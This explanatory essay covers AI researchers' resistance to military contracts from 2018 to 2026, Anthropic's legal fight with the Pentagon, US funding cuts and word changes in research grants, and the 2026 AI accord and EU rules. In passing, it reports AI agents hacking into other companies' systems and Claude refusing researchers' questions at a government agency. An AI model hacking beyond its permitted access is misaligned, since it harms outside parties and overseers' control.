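Also in April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). They feared that one of its centres was working with the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. Belfield counts this as a success for the boycott, but KAIST may have been correcting a misunderstanding rather than abandoning a plan. KAIST had more to lose from the boycott than any signatory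 did, since it could have lost 50 possible partners and each of them only one.

### Why researchers had so much power

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER in Cambridge, attributed these successes to AI researchers' shared culture and scarce skills. They attended the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and had already organised a boycott of a closed-access journal, which helped them agree on what to demand. Belfield compared them to earlier networks of experts who shared both knowledge and a policy aim, such as the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

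AI researchers had bargaining power because their skills were scarce. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A researcher who resigned could therefore expect to find a similar job elsewhere, while the employer would struggle to find a replacement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

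Google was also more exposed to public opinion than a company like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public.

Changes in researchers' bargaining power can change whether a company takes military work, even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects to earn $15 million from a defence contract, and 30 researchers will leave if it signs. If each costs $1 million to replace, signing would lose the company $15 million overall, so it refuses. If new graduates bring the cost of a replacement down to $400,000, the departures cost only $12 million and the company signs. It would also sign at the original replacement cost if it expected to earn $50 million from the contract.

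Belfield expected more people to train in AI, but did not know whether supply would grow faster than demand. He warned that newcomers who had not attended the same small conferences might be less united. His successful cases all involved people with both a shared culture and scarce skills, so they do not show which mattered more. Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also wrote open letters in 2018 opposing work for US immigration agencies, but it is less clear that they succeeded.

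### The return to defence contracts

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI Principles. In a signed announcement, Hassabis and another executive argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic signed its contract in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

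Anthropic was not opposed to military work. The US military already used its AI model, Claude, on classified systems. The Romanian newspaper article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul) cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop its restrictions, and the government then cancelled its contracts with the company. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Nolan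 (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying of Anthropic, "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers were weapons developers. The ban he described is much broader than the two limits in most news reports.

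### Researchers at rival companies

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly 1,000 signatures.

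The letter's signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). The organisers were trying to correct researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues accepted. The Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage had similarly changed what Americans thought others accepted, but the organisers had the advantage that the signatures came from the colleagues themselves.

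More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They said they were acting in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. A researcher could accept that argument and still be willing to work on weapons, so the brief is weaker evidence of a moral norm than the open letter.

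Sam Altman said on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI hoped to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

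Google employees again opposed military work in April 2026, while the company was negotiating a classified contract. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported on 27 April that more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the work. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

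The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* says the agreement contains some safeguards but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google told reporters that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In 2018 Google's leaders could not cite such a group of leading AI companies.

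### Anthropic's case in court

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the first designation, made under a law that concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a military system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, adds that Lin did not consider Anthropic's products a meaningful threat to national security.

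On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

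Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out weaknesses in the government's evidence. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

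The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it in public. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that the Pentagon was responding only to the refusal of a contract term. If Lin is right, researchers have reason to fear that stating a view about military AI could lose their employer government business. On the appeals court's reasoning, stating a view doesn't carry that risk, but an employer that acts on the view can still lose the business.

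On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

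Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its business did not depend on the Pentagon. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, a figure no court has assessed, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small company that relied on defence contracts would have had much worse alternatives.

### Defence money at universities

University researchers deal with the Pentagon mostly through grants. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied 7,187 calls for funding applications that the Pentagon issued between 2007 and 2023. They searched the calls by keyword, grouped those that the Pentagon reissued from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages by topic. They then read selected calls closely, but did not try to measure how common each kind of call was.

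Many researchers distinguish basic research, done without a particular application in mind, from applied research, and think that military money for basic research raises fewer moral problems. Widder and colleagues argue that the funding calls blur this distinction. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, asks for ambitious "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. It also aims to train students for the defence workforce. Another call, for basic research on laser sensing, suggests that the results could help artillery find targets.

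Calls for grant proposals often praise an existing method, then name the one problem that keeps it from working on a battlefield and use that problem to justify the next grant. Widder and colleagues conclude that officials steer research towards military uses, but that researchers also shape what officials want. Calls from 2017 and 2018 criticised deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and several forbade applicants to use it. A few years later, after deep learning had succeeded elsewhere, calls treated its military use as inevitable.

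Supporters of this funding say it pays for open science. The Pentagon defines basic research as study "directed toward greater knowledge", without specific products in mind, and says such knowledge later leads to practical uses. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, requires by default that researchers be free to publish their results. Hospitals and foreign universities can use published results as easily as an army can.

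Widder and colleagues answer that this openness has exceptions and that the university defines weapons narrowly. The university classed Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university itself had not mounted weapons on it. They also point out that basic and applied research together receive less than 10% of the department's research and development budget, and that basic research gets about a third as much as applied.

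A call for proposals shows what officials hope researchers will do, but not what the winners did or believed. Edward Feigenbaum's experience with DARPA suggests that military language in a proposal can leave the research unchanged. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the study, thanks the military for partly funding his work, so the money evidently did not stop him from criticising military funding. Researchers at a university that depends on defence grants may still find it easier not to ask what their results are for, and Widder and colleagues think calling research "basic" helps them avoid the question.

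### What each side thinks is right

The researchers who object want different things. Some would allow most military work but forbid a few uses. Kalinowski, for instance, said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. The Google employees who signed the April letter went further. They argued that AI systems can centralise power and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They opposed inhumane or extremely harmful uses in general, and said that this "includes lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but extends beyond", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026). Widder and colleagues object to the larger aim of American military dominance, and would prefer public money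 to be spent on diplomacy and de-escalation.

Defence officials argue that the country's safety and democracy depend on having better technology than its adversaries. On this view, a researcher who refuses to help leaves soldiers with worse equipment. The officials also object to private companies having so much influence over critical government work, since voters did not choose those companies. Altman made a related argument when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

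The objectors can reply that a lawful use may still be wrong, or that the law does not yet account for what AI makes possible. The two sides therefore disagree about who should set limits as well as what the limits should be. Better evidence about a model's error rate might settle whether it is safe to use in a weapon, but not who should set the limits.

### Whether opinion changed or dissent became more costly

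Employees won in 2018 and mostly lost in 2026:

| Date | Who objected | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 3,000 Google employees | Google to leave Project Maven | Google did not renew the contract |
| April 2018 | 50 researchers | No work on autonomous weapons at KAIST | KAIST said it would not do such work |
| February and March 2026 | Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI | No domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight | OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and Google later did too |
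| April 2026 | More than 600 Google employees | No classified military work | Google signed the same day |

Fewer Google employees signed the 2026 letter than the 2018 one, perhaps because fewer objected. Signing may also have seemed more dangerous after Google dismissed 28 employees in April 2024 following sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. And some employees may not have bothered to sign because Google had dropped its weapons pledge, which gave them less reason to expect a letter to work.

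The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" opposed only two uses, and its terms might well have allowed the analysis of drone footage that employees rejected in 2018. Either opinion had moved towards accepting some military work, or the organisers chose demands that more people would sign. The April letter shows that hundreds of employees still held the broader objection.

Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The question covered every kind of harm, so some may have left over advertising or privacy rather than military work. Neither this survey nor the 2019 survey of trust in militaries can show whether opinion changed after companies took the new contracts.

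There is better evidence that the consequences of refusing became more serious for company heads. In 2018 Google gave up one contract and kept its other customers. In 2026 the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and told other companies to stop using its products in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. An executive who privately agrees with the objectors now has a strong reason to sign a contract anyway.

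The Pentagon also had good alternatives in both years. Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's work on drone footage in 2018, and Widder and colleagues note that Maven later became a central project for Palantir. OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours. Researchers at one company can make a contract more difficult for their own employer, but the military loses little if another company will do the work. This was less of a problem for the KAIST boycott, because its signatories came from many institutions and targeted the one university they wanted to change.

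Employees did not lose in 2026 simply because their skills had become less scarce, since AI companies still paid very high salaries. Belfield had written that leading AI companies could work widely on autonomous weapons only if researchers, company managers and the government all agreed. The 2026 agreements cover classified military work more generally, and managers signed them without waiting for researchers to agree. Managers may have judged that few employee signatories would resign. Newspapers named only one person who left OpenAI in the first weeks after its agreement, although others may have left quietly.

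Opinion inside a company can also shift without anyone changing their mind, if the people most opposed to military work resign and new employees join knowing about the contracts. To find out whether this is happening, surveys would have to follow the same researchers from one employer to the next.

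## United States government messages on AI safety, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned one company's contract terms, but the US government has also tried to influence AI researchers in general. In 2025 it cancelled grants, removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute and warned against "ideological bias" in AI. In September 2026 President Trump signed an accord in which six companies promised to control the dangers of their most advanced systems.

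Politicians and agency heads sent these messages, and most of the AI experts in Pew's survey doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. But the government controlled money that universities would struggle to replace. The National Science Foundation (NSF) alone provides roughly a quarter of federal funding for universities, according to Government Executive (2026). Company researchers could give the messages less weight, because their employers pay for their work.

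### What NIST changed

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST, the US standards agency, had sent a new version of its agreement to outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists, and instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T, which, like Smith, relies on Wired's report.

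Some later accounts make stronger claims than Smith's. Biometric Update, a trade publication, says NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. That order would affect the research itself, whereas a scientist could keep measuring fairness after NIST dropped it from a list of skills. Smith's narrower account is safer to rely on, though it is also second-hand. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. This does not establish whether any of them worked differently as a result.

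The renaming of the U.S. AI Safety Institute is better documented. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted by MeriTalk.

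The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. A note that NIST later added to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says that the institute's taskforce on national security testing kept growing and included more than 10 agencies by May 2026. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, welcomed the continuation of the core mission under a new name. Both NIST and the group had reasons to stress continuity, but the taskforce's growth is some evidence that the work continued.

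Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reports that the institute said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, but it has since funded alignment research through the Alignment Project. Researchers who study how to control advanced AI could therefore treat the new names as mostly a change in wording, while those who study bias had more reason to believe that priorities had changed.

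Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to both. It sets no conditions on research grants, so it affects researchers mainly through employers that want to sell to the government. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, which AI safety researchers had studied for years.

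### The National Science Foundation's terminations

On 18 April 2025 the NSF published new priorities and cancelled hundreds of grants that did not fit them. NSF (2025) gives grants on DEI, environmental justice and misinformation as examples. The agency refuses to support work against misinformation if someone could use that work to restrict Americans' protected speech. The same page names AI as an administration priority. The message therefore threatened only some AI researchers, and someone working on faster training methods had little to fear from it.

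Robert Crease, who teaches at Stony Brook University and lost a grant that day, writes in Physics World that 400 other researchers received the same letter and that the NSF took back $233 million. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that the agency had terminated more than 1,700 grants by late May, nearly 200 of them at Harvard. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks the cancellations, found 19 more in April and May 2026. It notes that the NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025 and that suspended grants don't appear in public records, so nobody outside the agency has a complete count.

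Researchers often had to guess why they had lost their grants. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, held three NSF grants and lost the one she had considered totally safe, which funded work on helping people understand AI. She was given no reason, but told Zimmer and Miller (2025) of the New York Times that she suspected it was the word "misinformation" in the abstract. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes another grant, for research on nerve cells in the retina, that mentioned the "diversity" of immune cells and was cancelled for unclear reasons. Researchers can learn to fear a word from stories like these even if officials had some other reason for their decision.

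The NSF told applicants, "There is not a list of words." But Times Higher Education's *Trump’s anti-DEI research witch-hunt ‘absurd’ and ‘immoral’* had reported that the agency was checking approved grants against a long list of terms, including "inequity" and "marginalized". Both could be true if the list was only for staff use. An applicant who had read both would still have been wise to avoid the listed terms.

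The NSF refused to hear appeals, so some researchers and universities went to court. In June 2025 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that made the agency reinstate some awards. The lawsuits clearly show that the plaintiffs rejected the government's message, but getting the money back may not make researchers feel safe using the old words. The evidence on moves abroad is mostly about intentions. In a March 2025 poll by the journal Nature, about three-quarters of roughly 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the country. This is limited evidence of what AI researchers will do, because the respondents were self-selected Nature readers from across the sciences, and considering a move does not commit anyone to making one.

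### How to tell new words from new work

If a researcher deletes "fairness" from an abstract, the research may have changed, or the researcher may just have learned to leave the word out. Supporters and critics of the government's policy both recognise this problem. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* quotes an analyst who suspected that applicants were removing the language "while still pursuing the same sorts of ideologically tilted research". Counting words can't show which has happened, so a study needs to follow the same projects over time and compare their descriptions with something the funder's word check did not cover, such as the people enrolled, the data collected or the question that later papers answer.

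The best example comes from medicine. In March 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the public summaries of continuing grants before and after this instruction. Of 5,461 summaries that had contained a sensitive term, 39.7% no longer contained any a year later. The year before, only 4 of 5,242 had lost all such terms.

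NIH software reads the same summaries to calculate how much the agency spends on subjects such as minority health. Xie and colleagues could therefore compare the software's totals with records of clinical trials linked to the grants. The 2025 review did not govern those records.

| What happened afterwards | Summary unchanged | Name of the population removed from summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grant stayed in the minority health category | 99.4% | 15.7% |
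| Trial stopped early or paused | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Trial's entry criteria no longer named the population | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| New trial registered that named the population | 6.2% | 6.4% |

The rows cover different sets of projects, and the differences in the three trial rows could be chance, because they are small or rest on few trials. Still, the official count of minority health research fell sharply for the edited grants, while the trials changed much less.

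The research may have changed along with the vocabulary. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a population's name. They found that 49 had also revised an aim, treatment or outcome concerning that population, while 20 had changed only the wording. A revised aim could reflect new research or a more thorough attempt to disguise the same research, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from the edited record. They also could not tell whether researchers or NIH staff had made the edits.

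BMJ Group describes a separate analysis of 17,701 NIH grants, in which diversity language fell by half between October and November 2024. Trump had not yet taken office, so his 2025 orders can't have caused the drop. Some researchers may have anticipated the new government's wishes, or the grants awarded in those two months may have differed for other reasons. The same analysis followed 1,967 grants from 2024 to 2025 and found that their abstracts lost diversity words at ten times the rate of other words, which is harder to explain by a different mix of grants.

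### Caution without a grant at stake

The NIH could demand edits to its own grants, so obedience there is unsurprising. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked at papers the government had no direct control over. They collected 28,081 economics working papers, which economists post before any journal has reviewed them, and recorded whether each abstract used a flagged word in a passage about gender, race or the environment. Then they compared universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less:

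effect = (*H* after − *H* before) − (*L* after − *L* before)

*H* is the share of such papers at heavily dependent universities, and *L* is the share at the others. In an invented example, *H* falls from 12% to 10% while *L* rises from 12% to 12.5%, so the effect is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the change in *L* removes anything that affected all American economists equally, such as a change in fashion.

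The real estimate was a fall of about 2.5 to 2.7 points, depending on the calculation. The fall persisted when Rohner and colleagues left out every paper that acknowledged federal funding, so they think self-censorship explains it better than cancelled grants do. The result is fairly fragile, because the estimate shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when they classified each author by their own university instead of the whole team's.

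They also tried to tell whether researchers had changed their topics or only their wording. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so it wasn't limited to passing mentions. But this count missed any paper that kept its question and dropped every flagged word. They therefore had a language model judge each abstract's topic without using the word list. Flagged environmental words became rarer at the more dependent universities relative to the others, but environmental topics did not, which suggests that researchers kept the subject and changed the terms. The test is less useful for gender and race, because it is hard to write about either without a flagged word.

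Kelman expected compliance to depend on surveillance. In this case, some economists seem to have complied even though nobody was checking. They may have been unsure whether anyone was, or they may not have wanted to endanger colleagues in other departments who relied on federal grants. They could have acted for either reason without thinking less of research on gender, so a norm of caution can spread among people who disagree with the reason for it.

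No comparable study of AI researchers has yet appeared, but counts of papers on bias and fairness show no decline through 2025. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a survey of 692 papers on bias in AI, found 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the share of AI ethics papers on fairness stayed near 40% from 2020 to 2025. These figures do not separate out American researchers. Many papers published in 2025 also report work that began before the grant cancellations, so a decline caused by lost grants might not appear until 2027 or later.

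AI safety research changed over the same years. *Whose Safety?* reports that work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, defending and restricting them rose from 18% to 60%. The study links the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers systems to attack and defend. Governments were also putting more emphasis on security by the end of that period, but the chatbots came first, so their spread is the more plausible explanation.

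### Employees, company heads and the White House in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower AI development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate with one another and support international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him. Later that month Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

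Because the employees spoke in July, Amodei's September essay cannot have created their opinion. They may have changed his, but company leaders could also have influenced their staff for years before that. The heads of the leading companies had already signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and many employees had chosen to work for them knowing their views. Both groups may also have been reacting to events. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions these incidents as background to the accord.

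The companies' endorsements also make the signatures harder to interpret. The Google employees who opposed classified military work in April 2026 took some risk by contradicting their employer. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", their staff could sign it with their employers' approval. They still took some financial risk, because a slower pace could reduce the value of their shares. The signatures would be easier to interpret if we knew how many people signed before the companies took a position, and whether employees of companies that took no position signed at a similar rate.

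The White House accord followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
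- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign.

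The outside auditor resembles Amodei's proposal for evaluators, but the accord's four layers do nothing to slow development. If the companies influenced the government, they did so on the part of their message that was easiest for the government to accept. The accord also shows how much the administration's language had changed in 18 months, from reportedly deleting "AI safety" from a list of skills to asking companies to monitor the alignment of their models. This does not establish that norms among officials changed, because the companies had already largely agreed to the substance.

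On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. As a result, future studies' counts of the phrase "AI safety" in federal documents, or in grant applications written to match them, may fall steeply after September 2026 even if researchers keep doing the same work.

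### Binding rules in the European Union and Illinois

The European Union can legally require measures that are voluntary under the White House accord. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act's strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. Companies behind systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

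Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For most breaches by the makers of these models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The main way to avoid these powers is not to sell in Europe, which few large companies would choose.

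These rules affect research practice more than the accord does, because company staff have to run the tests and record the results. They hardly affect universities, since the act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and few academics could afford to train one above the threshold anyway. Illinois has also made audits of AI developers a legal requirement, while the accord relies on a promise that a company can quietly drop.

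By December 2026 the Commission's powers were only four months old, and there was no published evidence that either the European rules or the Illinois law had changed what researchers think they ought to do. The companies had started testing their models before the law required it, so a test report is weak evidence of such a change. It would be stronger evidence if researchers ran the same tests on models below the law's threshold, or delayed an internal project because of a result that no regulator would see, because they would be doing more than the law requires. Outsiders would need access to company records to check this, and at present only the companies can grant that access for models the law does not cover.
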